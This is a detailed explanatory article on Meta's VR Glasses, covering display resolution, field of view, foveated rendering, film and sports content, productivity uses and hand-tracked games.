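Meta's *Windows on the Future* (2025) describes Tiramisu, a prototype headset whose resolution exceeds what the company calls retinal, but whose picture covers only 33° by 33° and which is bulkier than today's headsets. Another Meta prototype, Boba 3, has an ultra-wide view. According to UploadVR (2025), it needs about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels per eye to reach 30 PPD in the centre. That is nearly three times as many pixels as the VR Glasses have. The same article reports a long-standing view at Meta that such a wide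 picture isn't worth the compromises in "weight, form factor, compute, and thermals". Meta was therefore unlikely to prioritise a wide view in a 100-gram device.

### A little under half the picture

A 70° picture is 2.8 metres wide if it appears two metres away. A 110° picture at the same distance is 5.7 metres wide.

For the whole picture, the fairest comparison is solid angle, which measures how much of the sphere around the eye an image covers. For a rectangular view with horizontal angle *a* and vertical angle *b*, the solid angle in steradians is 4 × arcsin(sin(*a*/2) × sin(*b*/2)). The calculation for each device is:

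- Meta VR Glasses: 4 × arcsin(sin 35° × sin 33°) = 1.27 steradians
- Quest 3: 4 × arcsin(sin 55° × sin 48°) = 2.62 steradians

The glasses' picture therefore covers about 49% as much of the wearer's view as the Quest 3's. The online field-of-view simulator gives 44% because it multiplies degrees as if the view were flat, which exaggerates the size of wide pictures. The half-sphere in front of the wearer is 6.28 steradians, so the glasses' picture fills about a fifth of it and the Quest 3's about two-fifths.

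Some reports make the difference in field of view between the glasses and the Quest 3 look smaller. Android Central gives the glasses 85° and calls this 25 degrees narrower than the Quest 3. TWiT.tv's summary gives Scott Stein's figure as about 84°. Both figures are probably diagonal, since Heaney lists a diagonal of 87°, but the Quest 3's 110° is horizontal. The Quest 3's diagonal, calculated the same way, is about 122°, so the difference is about 35 degrees diagonally and 40 degrees horizontally.

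The advertised angle may also be a best case, because people see less through a lens, as through a window, when they move back from it. If the eye sat 15 millimetres from a lens that just allowed a 70° view, moving it back another three millimetres would cut the view to about 60°. Meta has not published the real distance, but the nose pads that make the glasses comfortable may also affect how much of the picture the wearer sees.

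Android Central's Sutrich found the view narrower than a Quest's but wider than that of the best smart glasses. Whether a field of view impresses people depends partly on the type of device. Engadget's reviewer counted the 70-degree field of view of Orion, Meta's transparent augmented reality prototype, among its most impressive features, though that figure was probably diagonal. The VR Glasses have a larger picture than Orion, but it seems like a step back for a VR device.

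### What 37 PPD and "5K" mean

If 2,412 pixels cover 70 degrees horizontally, the average is 34.5 pixels per degree (PPD). Vertically, 2,288 pixels over 66 degrees gives 34.7. Meta's figure of 37 is higher, probably because of the lens. VR lenses usually magnify the edges of the display more than the middle, so the pixels look more densely packed in the centre, where people look most. UploadVR describes the Quest's 25 PPD as its "central angular resolution", and Meta is presumably quoting the central figure for the glasses too.

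It is therefore reasonable to compare the glasses' 37 PPD with the Quest 3's 25, which gives the glasses a 48% advantage at the centre. Android Central's figure of 20 PPD for the Quest 3 is closer to the average across that headset's whole picture, so comparing it with the central 37 overstates the glasses' advantage.

The "5K" label, which counts the width of both panels together, has caused more confusion. *Meta's new featherweight VR Glasses take a swing at Apple Vision Pro* (Mehta, 2026) reports "5K resolution per eye", but 5,000 pixels over 70 degrees would average more than 70 PPD, about twice what Meta advertises. *Meta VR Glasses bring us a lighter, more comfortable take* (Williams, 2026) correctly calls the display 5K overall. Even that is generous, because the two eyes see nearly the same scene from slightly different positions, so the second panel adds depth but does not double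 the detail. A single 2.4K screen is a better comparison for the glasses than a 5K monitor.

### How close this comes to normal eyesight

Someone with 20/20 vision can read letters whose strokes are one-sixtieth of a degree thick. A display needs at least one pixel across each stroke, so 60 pixels per degree (PPD) is the usual target for matching 20/20 vision.

The eye can detect finer patterns than this. In *Resolution limit of the eye* (2025), Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk moved a screen towards and away from viewers and asked them to tell a fine pattern from a plain one. The average limit at the centre of vision was 94 PPD for black-and-white patterns, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. Meta's glasses reach 62% of the 60 PPD target and 39% of the 94 PPD limit, so the picture could be much sharper.

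The table converts several PPD figures to the eyesight scale opticians use, assuming one pixel per letter stroke. The figure for the first Oculus development kit comes from UploadVR, and the figure for Orion comes from Road to VR's *Meta Orion Interview Dives Deep Into Details Like Resolution, Battery Life*. Android Central's *Inside the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses* gives the figure for those glasses, which have a small display in one lens.

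| Picture | PPD | Roughly equivalent eyesight |
|---|---|---|
| Oculus development kit (2013) | 6 | 20/200 |
| Orion | 13 | 20/92 |
| Quest 3 passthrough | 18 | 20/67 |
| Quest 3 | 25 | 20/48 |
| Meta VR Glasses passthrough | 26 | 20/46 |
| Vision Pro | 34 | 20/35 |
| Meta VR Glasses | 37 | 20/32 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | 42 | 20/29 |

UploadVR's joke that the 2013 kit was "legally blind" is accurate, since 20/200 is the American threshold for legal blindness. The Ray-Ban Display has only 600 by 600 pixels, but it is the sharpest device in the table because they cover about 14 degrees, an area Android Central compares to a postage stamp.

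These conversions overstate sharpness because they assume a perfect lens and a still head, but they are consistent with what people saw. Pero watched an immersive concert without the obvious fuzziness he associates with a Quest 3, and Sutrich called the panels "incredibly bright and crisp". The improvement from about 20/48 to 20/32 is large enough to notice within a minute.

### How large a film has to be

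The sharpness of a film in the glasses depends on the size of the virtual screen. A high-definition film is 1,920 pixels wide, so at 37 PPD the screen must be 1,920 ÷ 37, or about 52 degrees, wide to show every pixel. A screen that wide looks as large as an 88-inch television two metres away, and it fits inside the 70-degree view.

A 4K film is 3,840 pixels wide and would have to span 104 degrees to show every pixel, far more than the glasses can display. The display is only 2,412 pixels wide, so even a film that fills the whole view loses more than a third of its horizontal detail. At the average of 34.5 pixels per degree, the required width rises to 111 degrees for a 4K film and 56 degrees for a 1080p film.

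Enlarging a high-definition film to fill 70 degrees adds no detail, because the film supplies only 27 pixels per degree at that size. A 4K copy would look better, even though the glasses can't show all of its detail. It would probably also look slightly better at 52 degrees. The virtual screen stays fixed in space while the head moves, so the film's pixels rarely line up exactly with the display's, and the software has to blend neighbouring ones. Extra detail in the film makes the blending less visible.

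### Drawing detail only where the eye looks

The puck has to draw each picture of a game or virtual room, up to 120 times a second, whereas a film's pictures are already made. Eye-tracked foveated rendering makes this feasible by drawing full detail only where the wearer is looking. The software finds that point from the calibration dots at setup, which it uses to learn how the eyes look to the cameras when they point in known directions. Outside the sharp patch, the puck calculates one colour for each block of several pixels, and it blends the border between the sharp and coarse areas. It checks the eyes again for each new picture.

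Suppose the sharp patch is 20 degrees square and the puck draws the rest at half resolution in each direction. The patch contains about 480,000 of the panel's 5.5 million pixels. For the other 5 million, the puck calculates only one pixel in four, or about 1.3 million. The number of pixels it calculates falls by nearly 70%, from 5.5 million to 1.7 million.

Real savings are smaller, because a game also has to work out physics and the positions of objects, which takes the same amount of computing at any resolution. When Meta introduced the technique on the Quest Pro in 2022, it told developers to expect savings of roughly 33 to 45% on the graphics chip. Blurring the edges of the picture without tracking the eyes saved about 26 to 36%. Eye tracking is therefore useful, but it doesn't greatly increase what a mobile chip can draw.

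The wearer should not notice any of this if the patch keeps up with the eye. Albert, Patney, Luebke and Kim found in *Latency Requirements for Foveated Rendering in Virtual Reality* (2017) that people tolerated a delay of 50 to 70 milliseconds between an eye movement and the updated picture. At 120 frames a second, that is six to eight frames. Pero noticed no lag or inaccuracy in the eye tracking when he used it to control menus, which is encouraging, though choosing a large button requires less precision than hiding a blurred area.

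Foveated rendering helps games use more of the panel's 37 pixels per degree, but cannot raise that limit. Quest 3 games draw 1,680 by 1,760 pixels per eye by default, fewer than the Quest 3's panel has, and the system stretches the image to fit. Across the glasses' 70 degrees, the same 1,680 pixels would average 24 per degree, so a Quest 3 game should look sharper in the glasses even without other changes.

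Drawing less also produces less heat, which matters because the puck may be hard to cool. Andrew Williams says the wearer should clip it to a belt because a trouser pocket would block its fans.

### Dark scenes, brightness and fast head turns

Night scenes should look much better on the micro-OLED displays than on the Quest 3's LCD panels, but how much better depends on how much light gets in around the glasses.

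With white at 100 nits (a unit of brightness), an LCD with a contrast of 1,000 to 1 would show black at 0.1 nits, and a micro-OLED would show it at zero. If stray room light adds one nit to everything the eye sees, the contrast falls to about 92 to 1 on the LCD and 101 to 1 on the micro-OLED, so the more expensive micro-OLED loses almost all of its advantage. A dark room or good light blockers would restore it. Stray light also reduces the benefit of Dolby Vision, a format for high-contrast video that the glasses support.

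Brightness is harder to assess because Heaney's specifications don't include it. Meta says Tiramisu's 1,400 nits are 14 times the Quest 3's brightness, which puts the Quest 3 at about 100 nits. A conventional pancake lens loses at least seven-eighths of the light from a micro-OLED display, so the panel has to be far brighter than the picture the wearer sees. Sutrich and Pero had no complaints about brightness, but Pero's room was fairly dim.

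Head movement can blur even a sharp display. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second and each image stays lit for the full 1/120 of a second, the picture smears across 0.8 degrees, or about 31 pixels. Headsets avoid this by flashing each image briefly and leaving the display dark until the next one. A two-millisecond flash would cut the smear to about seven pixels but also dim the picture. Meta has not said how long its displays stay lit. Reviewers could check for blur by reading a line of text while slowly shaking their heads.

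### The room through the cameras

Passthrough video on the glasses has a resolution of 26 pixels per degree, 44% higher than on the Quest 3. It is still clearly less detailed than the virtual objects placed on top of it, so a virtual screen can look crisper than the real bookshelf behind it.

The narrow field of view also reduces the camera resolution needed for passthrough. According to heise's *Meta's new VR prototypes explore the limits of technology*, the Quest 3 uses 4-megapixel cameras for passthrough and the Vision Pro uses cameras of around 6.5 megapixels. Covering 70° by 66° at 26 PPD takes about 3.1 million pixels, fewer than the roughly 3.4 million needed to cover 110° by 96° at 18 PPD. Meta could therefore get the sharper view from a camera no better than the Quest 3's by having it capture a smaller part of the room.

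A letter two millimetres tall on a phone held 35 centimetres away is about six pixels high in the Quest's passthrough and between eight and nine in the glasses. Six pixels are barely enough to tell an *e* from an *a*, so small text that is hard to read through the Quest should be readable through the glasses. Camera noise in a dim room could undo some of that gain. Stein found the passthrough crisp, according to TWiT.tv. A wearer who can't read something through the cameras can look at it under the frame.

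### What a narrower view does to presence and sickness

Researchers call the feeling of being inside a virtual place "presence". The best-known experiment on how field of view affects it is *Effects of field of view on presence, enjoyment, memory, and simulator sickness in a virtual environment*, by Lin, Duh, Parker and colleagues (2002). Ten people sat in a driving simulator while a virtual world covered 60, 100, 140 or 180 degrees of their view. Presence and motion sickness both increased with the angle, but levelled off beyond 140 degrees.

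Both 70 and 110 degrees fall in the range where field of view still made a difference, so the study supports the players who expect the glasses to feel less immersive. It does not show how large the loss will be. The study was small and used projection screens, and its participants did not walk around or reach for things as Quest players do.

*How Immersive Is Enough?* (Cummings and Bailenson, 2016) drew on much more data, combining the results of 83 studies. A wider view, better tracking of the user's movements and 3D images increased presence more than most other features did, including picture quality. Meta gave up some width of view for a sharper picture, so it lost some of a feature that matters more for presence to improve one that matters less. The trade makes more sense for films and text, where people mainly need to see clearly.

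A narrow view may also make VR easier to tolerate. Motion sickness often starts when people see movement that their inner ear does not sense, and movement at the edges of vision contributes strongly to the feeling of moving. In *Combating VR Sickness through Subtle Dynamic Field-of-View Modification* (2016), Fernandes and Feiner used software that gradually darkened the edges of the picture while people moved through a virtual world, then opened the view again when they stopped. Participants felt less sick and did not report feeling less present in the virtual world.

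Many VR games now offer a similar setting. The experiment found no loss of presence, but that may not carry over to the glasses, because their border is permanent and people may learn to ignore it or find it irritating. The reduction in sickness seems more likely to carry over. Someone who gets ill in fast Quest games might reasonably hope to feel better with the glasses, but it would be sensible to try them before paying $1,300.

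### With and without the light blockers

The geometry supports Heaney's view that the glasses are best in passthrough with the periphery open. A Quest surrounds its 110 degrees of camera video with darkness, whereas someone walking to the kitchen in the glasses would directly see a child or dog approaching from the side.

For this to feel natural, the video and the room have to match in brightness. A white wall in a well-lit office is about 130 nits, which a VR display can plausibly come close to. White paper in direct sun can exceed 20,000 nits. Outdoors, the video in the middle of the wearer's view would look dim, and more so than in a closed headset, because the wearer can see the real brightness all around it. This is a good reason to test the glasses in full sun, as Pero wants to do.

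In full VR, the glasses have drawbacks with the light blockers on or off. With them on, Heaney expects the glasses to feel "far less immersive" than a Quest. The binoculars comparison that Skarredghost reports from players also fits this setup best. With the blockers off, the wearer sees the real room around the virtual world, which weakens the illusion but gives the brain something steady to compare with the moving picture. The Engadget reviewer, who easily gets motion sick in VR games, never felt disoriented while playing on Orion, where the room stayed visible throughout. This is one person's experience, and Orion's games were gentler than many VR games.

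The narrow view in VR bothered the people who tried Meta's glasses less than Heaney's prediction suggests. Pero thought the immersive concert and basketball clips "really did feel like VR" and found Beat Saber immersive and quick. In TechRadar, Ulanoff called the glasses engrossing. Andrew Williams, writing from the specifications, compared the picture to a screen hanging in the air.

These impressions can all be right, because how noticeable the narrow view is depends on the content. A singer on a stage or a player on a court keeps the viewer's attention near the centre of the picture, and Beat Saber sends its blocks straight at the player. In a game where enemies come from the side, the player would notice the narrow view much sooner. A player looking straight ahead in a Quest can notice something 50 degrees to the left, but in the glasses it would be 15 degrees beyond the edge of the picture,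 and the player would have to turn their head to see it.

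## Films, live sport, web browsing and work

The narrow field of view matters less for films than for games, so having enough to watch matters more to a viewer. The title of Meta's announcement mentions the cinema before the courtside seat and the workspace, and the company has named far more partners for films than for sport or work.

### Films and television

The table follows the list in HD-Numérique's *Meta dévoile les VR Glasses pour un cinéma VR personnel léger* (2026), except for the date of the Lightstorm films, which comes from *Meta Connect 2026* (2026).

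| Service or studio | What Meta has announced | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disney+ | 3D films, including *Avengers* and *Black Panther* | from November 2026, in some countries |
| Disney Immersive Cinema by ILM | VR versions of *Avengers: Infinity War* and *Star Wars: A New Hope* | no date given |
| Peacock, HBO Max, Paramount+ | their 3D catalogues | no date given |
| Prime Video, YouTube, DIRECTV, AMC+, Crunchyroll, Plex, Tubi | a place in Meta's TV app | no date given |
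| Films to rent or buy | hundreds in the US on Quest, then thousands internationally | late 2026, then by the launch of the glasses |
| Lionsgate | older 3D films | by the launch of the glasses |
| Lightstorm Vision (James Cameron's company) | blockbusters newly converted to 3D | 2027 |

Much of this is also for Quest owners. The Disney+ films were due months before anyone could buy the glasses, so they must run on existing headsets. Disney+ had already brought its app to Quest in the United States in December 2025 (Disney+, 2025). The app also carries Hulu and ESPN programmes, according to Jaloza's *Disney+ Brings a Massive Catalog of Entertainment Content to Meta Quest Today*. A Quest 3 owner therefore doesn't need the glasses to watch these films, though the glasses would show them more sharply and be lighter on the face.

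The app from Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the effects company behind *Star Wars*, shows versions of films with added surroundings and effects that extend the story past the edge of the frame. These additions will have less room in the glasses than in a Quest.

Netflix is the obvious omission from HD-Numérique's list, although the list ends with "other services". Virtual Reality News reported in 2025 that both Netflix and HBO were absent from Horizon TV, Meta's hub for video apps. HBO Max has since joined, so Netflix could too. Quest owners have been able to watch Netflix in the headset's web browser, and that should work on the glasses, but a browser is little use for saving films to watch offline.

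The 3D films may be the best reason to watch on this device instead of a television. Manufacturers stopped selling 3D televisions around 2017, so few people can watch a 3D film at home. In a cinema, both eyes look at the same screen, and the filters that separate the two images make the picture darker. The glasses have a display for each eye, so they need no filters. heise online's *Meta Connect*, a report on the 2025 event, quotes Cameron, a business partner of Meta, as saying that watching on a Quest 3 was "like having my own cinema at home".

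Few accounts describe watching ordinary films on the glasses. Pero watched concert and basketball clips, both of which surround the viewer, and he doesn't mention a conventional film. Someone buying the glasses to watch films would want to know how a dark two-hour drama looks with light coming in at the sides.

### What the Dolby and IMAX labels mean

Dolby Vision is a format for high dynamic range video, which has brighter highlights and more shades between dark and light than standard video. The file includes data on the brightness of each scene, which a device uses to adjust the scene to what its display can show, so that a candle in a dark room doesn't turn into a white blob. The Dolby Vision label doesn't guarantee any particular brightness, and only some films use the format. Dataconomy reports that some Disney+ titles stream in Dolby Vision on Quest.

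An ordinary surround mix assigns each sound to a speaker, whereas a Dolby Atmos mix can store a sound together with its position in space. The playback device then calculates how to reproduce it. The glasses have only two small speakers, one in each arm, so to make a helicopter seem overhead, they have to imitate the slight differences in timing and tone that a real one would produce at each ear. Disney+ reserves Atmos for Premium subscribers, according to Dataconomy.

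Heaney calls the glasses the first VR device to support Atmos. This seems to conflict with heise online's report that Horizon TV already had Atmos in 2025, unless Heaney means something narrower, such as Atmos through the built-in speakers.

IMAX Enhanced is a certification scheme for home equipment and films, which IMAX runs with the audio company DTS. Gizchina reports that the glasses are the first VR device to be certified. Many blockbusters are 2.39 times as wide as they are high, but the IMAX versions of some expand to 1.90:1 for certain scenes, which makes the picture 26% taller at the same width. A 1.90:1 picture is slightly shorter than a 16:9 (1.78:1) television picture of the same width, although Mehta describes it as slightly taller.

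The taller format suits the glasses because their view is almost square, and a wider film would leave a lot of unused space above and below it. These versions are hardly exclusive to the glasses, since Disney+ streams them to ordinary televisions and Dataconomy mentions them among the Marvel and Pixar titles on Quest. The certificate gives some assurance of quality, but it doesn't make a 70-degree view comparable to an IMAX auditorium.

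### Live sport

Mehta reports that Meta is working with ESPN on live sport in 8K with a 180-degree view, which may also come to Quest headsets. *Meta Connect 2026* puts the total at more than 100 live sports events a year. Mehta doesn't name any leagues. Basketball is the most likely sport, because Pero's demonstration used a clip of the New York Knicks and Meta already advertises live NBA and WNBA games on Quest, but the clip doesn't confirm which events will be shown.

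To film a game this way, a broadcaster puts a camera beside the court with two very wide lenses, set about as far apart as human eyes. Each lens records the picture for one eye, which gives depth. The broadcast covers everything in front of the camera, and the viewer's device shows whichever part the viewer turns towards. The viewer can't move closer, so the production team has to choose the camera's position well or offer several. When Meta (2022) launched the sports app Xtadium on Quest, the app offered up to eight camera angles, optional statistics and private watch parties.

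Camera position matters more with a narrow field of view. If the camera is two metres outside the sideline of an NBA court, level with the halfway line, each basket is about 53 degrees to one side. A Quest 3 can barely fit both into its 110-degree view, while the glasses show neither until the viewer turns. Viewers would have to turn their heads back and forth all game to follow the ball, as a spectator in that seat would, though the low weight of the glasses should make this easier. A camera behind one basket would require much less turning, but play at the far end would look small.

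The "8K" figure is ambiguous. If each eye gets a full 8K picture, the video has about 43 pixels per degree, more than the glasses can show. If the two eyes share one 8K frame side by side, each gets about 21, and the game will look softer than a film.

A hundred live events would be an improvement on what Meta has offered before if they are immersive, but most of the events in two earlier packages were not. In *Basketball Diaries*, Meta announced 52 live NBA games for 2023, of which five were in 180 degrees, and those showed both eyes the same picture. In *What to Watch* (2025), it promoted all 63 matches of football's Club World Cup on the streaming service DAZN, with immersive video for only the final four. At those rates, 100 live events would include between six and ten immersive ones. ESPN may well do better, though it would take a schedule to confirm that.

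Even if all 100 are immersive, they won't replace a sports subscription. The NBA alone plays 1,230 regular-season games, so a fan of one team might get only a handful. Sports rights are also sold country by country. Xtadium launched only in the United States, and ESPN's main audience is American, so buyers in Europe can't count on the courtside seat until a local broadcaster signs up. Americans may face restrictions too, because the NBA's League Pass service usually blocks live games involving the viewer's local team.

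### Browsing the web

The glasses run the same operating system as the Quest 3, so they should have its web browser, which opens pages as flat windows in the room. The main change is in how people use it. Pero selected things by looking at them and pinching his fingers, and scrolled by making a fist and sliding his thumb over the top.

This worked smoothly for him in menus, but web pages are harder. Eye trackers in headsets are often off by about a degree, while a line of ordinary text on a large virtual screen may be only half a degree high. Someone trying to open one link in a dense list could easily select its neighbour. Enlarging the page helps, and the puck might too. Mehta says its touch-sensitive surface works as a trackpad, which lets the wearer move a pointer by small, steady amounts with a hand in their lap.

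### Virtual monitors and the desk keyboard

For work, Gizchina describes several large virtual displays that the wearer can place wherever they like. Pero had three side by side. Turning to look at them is natural enough, but a monitor large enough to show every pixel of a full-HD desktop fills about three-quarters of the glasses' view, so the wearer sees little more than one at a time. A new message on the left-hand screen, which the wearer would notice with three real monitors, may therefore be out of sight.

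Meta's claim that the display is good for reading text, which Takahashi repeats, is plausible given that the glasses have more pixels per degree than the Quest 3. A typical laptop at normal viewing distance still has considerably more. The glasses' advantages are larger screens and privacy, since a neighbour can't read them.

The keyboard "projected" onto a desk appears only in the glasses' displays. When Pero put his hands on the desk, the glasses scanned the surface and showed a keyboard on it. The cameras then track the fingertips, and the software has to distinguish a touch from a near miss of a few millimetres, seen from above and sometimes with the hand blocking the view. The typist can't feel the edges of the keys or rest their fingers on them. Faster software would fix the lag Pero noticed, but there would still be no physical keys, so the keyboard suits a search or a short reply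 better than a report.

A laptop is better for longer writing because it has a real keyboard and its own programs. The glasses would act as its monitor through the wired USB-C connection that Scott Stein described. Buyers should check that their model is compatible, because USB-C ports that look identical can differ, and those on many cheaper phones can't send video. If the puck accepts the usual standard, DisplayPort over USB-C, most recent laptops should work, as should iPhones from the iPhone 15 onwards and Samsung's Galaxy S phones. Third-party apps such as Virtual Desktop and Immersed already show a Windows or Mac desktop on Quest over Wi-Fi, and they should work on the glasses too.

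The people who spent a working week in a Quest 2 felt less productive than at a desk, and so far there are only opinions about how productive people would be in the glasses. Gizchina's writer finds the idea of private screens on a plane or in a hotel more convincing than the usual case for working in VR. Pero doubted that virtual monitors would be useful anywhere except on a plane.

### A film and two hours of writing on a flight

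Suppose a passenger on a flight of about six hours from New York to Los Angeles plans to watch *Black Panther* in 3D and then write for two hours. The film lasts two hours and 14 minutes.

Aircraft Wi-Fi is seldom good enough for a high-quality 3D stream, so the passenger needs to download the film to the puck before leaving home. A 4K copy at 20 megabits a second would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits easily. But the streaming service may not allow downloads of its 3D films on this device. The passenger can check that the film works offline by switching off the Wi-Fi and playing it the night before.

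On a plane, a headset's virtual screen can drift away because its motion sensors register the aircraft turning while its cameras record seats that stay still. Meta added a travel mode to Quest headsets in 2024 to deal with this, and the glasses will probably have it too. The cameras will also have trouble tracking the passenger's hands when the crew dims the lights. The passenger should still be able to pause the film with the trackpad on the puck, which doesn't need the cameras to detect touch.

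Watching a film should be the easy part of using the glasses on a plane. The screen stays at a comfortable height even when the person in front reclines, and the passenger can see the drinks trolley coming. Light blockers would help if a neighbour has the window blind up. Engine noise would make the speakers in the arms harder to hear, and their sound might annoy the person in the next seat, so earbuds are the better choice. Large noise-cancelling headphones would press on the arms.

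By the end of the film, the puck would have about 45 minutes left of its rated three hours, so the passenger would need a working seat socket or a power bank for the writing. Gizchina reports that the system can stay connected to power while in use, a point Heaney and Jewiss left open.

Writing on the tray table with the virtual keyboard is the weakest part of the plan. The tray shakes, and the cameras may miss keystrokes in a dark cabin. A browser-based document may also fail to open without a connection. Wiring a laptop to the glasses avoids most of these problems. Connecting it over Wi-Fi is less dependable on a plane, because aircraft networks often stop passengers' devices from connecting to each other.

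The passenger could then put one large monitor straight ahead and keep the laptop's lid low, which would help in a cramped seat or with a confidential document. Three monitors would be awkward because, as Pero points out, using the side ones would mean staring at a seatmate's head. The laptop also already has a sharp screen that needs no second battery, so the glasses have to be enough of an improvement on that screen to justify the extra cable.

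## Games and control without controllers

The standard box for Meta VR Glasses has no controllers, so buyers initially control the device with only their eyes, hands and voice. A film needs little control beyond play and pause, but an action game can require several quick, precise movements every second. Quest players make these movements with a controller in each hand.

### Look, then pinch

To open an app, the wearer looks at its icon and pinches thumb and forefinger together. The eyes work like a mouse pointer and the pinch like a click. The pinch is necessary because people often look at things without wanting to select them.

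Eye trackers usually shine invisible infrared light onto each eye. The light leaves small reflections on the surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves further than the reflections, so software can work out the direction of gaze from their relative positions. The error is usually about one degree, or 3.5 centimetres on a menu two metres away.

The outward cameras follow the hands. Software finds each hand in the video, estimates where its joints are, and compares the views from different cameras to place it in three dimensions. When the tips of the thumb and finger meet, the software registers a pinch. People's eyes often move on to the next thing just before their fingers close, so the software has to take into account where the wearer was looking a moment earlier.

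This method lets the hand stay low and relaxed, as long as a camera can see it. Meta's earlier Direct Touch feature for Quest had people poke at menus floating in front of them. In 2023, a reviewer for The Verge could not trust that a poke would register and found the feature frustrating after a few minutes (*Meta quest direct touch hand tracking v50 vr interaction future*).

Reviewers liked the new controls. Bell preferred them to a controller, and Ulanoff, writing in TechRadar, found the glasses intuitive. Pero thought Meta's gestures felt much smoother than those on Specs, Snap's augmented reality glasses, which he had recently tried and whose tracking he called "jittery at best". He guessed that the puck made the difference.

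Stein and Pero reported small problems. Stein had doubts about accuracy, and Pero found the virtual keyboard laggy but allowed that this might be a bug in the demonstration. Typing needs faster and finer tracking than choosing an icon, so faults could reasonably appear there first. Many games also need tracking closer to what typing requires.

Some people will find these controls difficult however well the tracking works. A squint can interfere with eye tracking, and arthritis can make repeated pinching painful. People with these conditions may need controllers even for menus.

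### What a controller adds

Each of Meta's Touch Plus controllers has a thumbstick, two triggers and several buttons. In a typical VR shooter, the player walks with the left stick, turns with the right, fires with one trigger and grips objects with the other, and can do all four at once without looking down. Software can reliably distinguish far fewer signals from bare hands, and walking is especially awkward without a stick. Designers can let players point to a spot and teleport there, or make games where the player stays in one place.

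Controllers also vibrate to confirm that a sword has hit something or that a button press has registered, feedback that bare hands don't get. Meta's Orion prototype partly solved this with a wristband. Coulombe, who tried Orion for UploadVR, was "absolutely delighted" to feel it vibrate whenever it recognised a gesture. The VR Glasses' scrolling gesture comes from Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which also come with a wristband, but Pero notes that the VR Glasses use no such extra hardware, so games will have to confirm hits with sound and visual effects.

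A hand can also move out of the cameras' view, as when a player reaches over one shoulder for an arrow or swings an arm behind the head to throw a ball. A controller contains motion sensors, so the system can estimate its path for a moment after the cameras lose it. With a bare hand, the software has to guess or wait for the hand to reappear. Even a hand in front of the face can hide its own fingers. If the player points an imaginary gun forward, the back of the hand may block the cameras' view of the trigger finger.

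Fast movement is even harder to track. If a camera takes 60 pictures a second, a fist moving at three metres a second travels five centimetres between pictures. If the system needs another 50 milliseconds to find the hand and update the display, the virtual fist could trail the real one by 15 centimetres. Software can reduce this lag by predicting where the hand is going, but predictions fail when the player suddenly changes direction. Meta has not published the frame rate of the glasses' hand cameras, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

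### Which Quest games work

Tocchio (2026) confirms in *Every New Game & Game Update Announced For Meta VR Glasses* that the glasses will run every Quest game. But someone with only the standard box will not be able to play all of them, because some, such as Resident Evil 4 on Quest, need buttons and sticks to move, aim and reload.

For such games, players will have to reuse controllers from a Quest 3 or 3S, buy a pair separately or find the retail bundle. Heaney mentions only Touch Plus controllers, so those from a Quest 2 may not work. Quest 3 owners who sell their headset to help pay for the glasses may want to keep its controllers, although that would lower the resale price.

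Some Quest games already work with bare hands, including the puzzle game Cubism. Others let players use their hands in the menus but require a controller later. In 2023, The Verge's reviewer found that many apps would not open without one, including Horizon Worlds, Meta's social network.

To encourage developers to fix this, Meta announced a $1 million competition at Connect, according to Luna (2026) in *Meta Launches $1 Million Competition For "Hands-First" Apps Ahead Of VR Glasses*. The rules set this test: "can someone complete the entire experience without ever pairing a controller?" Entries closed on 18 November. The competition has 20 prizes of up to $100,000, with $405,000 for new apps and the same amount for existing apps that developers have adapted or significantly updated. Games get $300,000 of that, the same as entertainment and somewhat more than productivity.

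The money for existing apps may matter more to early buyers, since they could play a popular game with good hand controls on the first day. But converting a game can take a lot of work. A developer who replaces a thumbstick with a pointing gesture may also have to redesign the levels, because players will move through them differently.

Android Central reports that 75 new hand-tracking games will be available at launch. "New" probably includes updated Quest games, because Tocchio's list of the Connect announcements has only seven new titles and the Beat Saber update. Android Central gives Ace Attorney and Two Point Hospital as examples, but UploadVR's reports don't confirm either for launch day. The figure is best read as Meta's target until the company publishes a full list, which would also show how many of the games are substantial rather than short or simple.

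### Xbox games on a virtual screen

Xbox Cloud Gaming gives the glasses a second library of games. Each game runs on a Microsoft server, which streams video to the device and receives the player's button presses. The puck only has to show the video, so users can play console games that its chip could not run.

Xbox advertises hundreds of games for Quest headsets through its Game Pass subscription, along with some games that players already own. Saved progress carries over between the headset, a console and PC. According to Meta's Quest help page *Difficulties redeeming promotion codes*, the service opens as a flat panel that the player can move around the room. The service isn't available in Iceland or Taiwan.

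These are ordinary games on a large screen, not VR games. They suit the glasses well because a flat screen can fit entirely within their narrower view. Pero played the racing game Forza this way and thought it ran "surprisingly smoothly" for a streamed game.

Delay is the usual weakness of streaming. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a car going 200 kilometres an hour travels nearly six metres before the player sees it respond to the wheel. Meta recommends on its help page playing near the Wi-Fi router and connecting an Xbox controller to the Quest by USB-C cable. On the glasses, the cable would presumably connect to the puck, where it might occupy the port needed for charging.

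Cloud gaming doesn't make up for the missing controllers, because most Xbox games need a gamepad. But many people who play these games already own one, and the streaming service on Quest works with Xbox gamepads. For those who also have a Game Pass subscription and a good connection, the standard box may be enough.

### Ace Attorney in VR

Phoenix Wright Ace Attorney: Dual Destinies VR is one of the best-known names among the new games. Capcom's Ace Attorney series began on Nintendo's Game Boy Advance in 2001 and follows Phoenix Wright, a defence lawyer whose clients usually look guilty. The player searches for evidence, then questions witnesses in court. When a statement contradicts the evidence, the player presents the conflicting item and Wright shouts "Objection!"

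The original Dual Destinies, the fifth main Ace Attorney game, came out on the Nintendo 3DS in 2013. Capcom rereleased it in 2024 in a collection for consoles and PC. Tocchio (2026), in *Phoenix Wright Ace Attorney*, describes the new version as made for VR and the first VR game in the series. Lada (2026), in *Phoenix Wright*, calls it a remake. According to Gematsu's *Phoenix Wright* (2026), AMATA Games is making it under licence from Capcom.

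Players take the roles of Wright and two colleagues, Apollo Justice and Athena Cykes. They examine crime scenes in 3D, which could change the investigations more than the trials. On a 3DS, the player moves a pointer over a picture of the room. In VR, the player could lean over a desk or look behind a door, and a clue could depend on seeing the room from the right place. Capcom has not said how freely players can move.

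In court, players use hand gestures to present evidence and point at lying witnesses. Both suit hand tracking because each is one large movement in front of the cameras, and a slight delay does no harm. A designer could have the game wait until the gesture is clear.

The player can also shout "Objection!", and the game will recognise it. The Nintendo DS games already let players shout into the console's microphone. Shouting should be more fun when facing a witness who appears life-size, though it is unsuitable on a plane.

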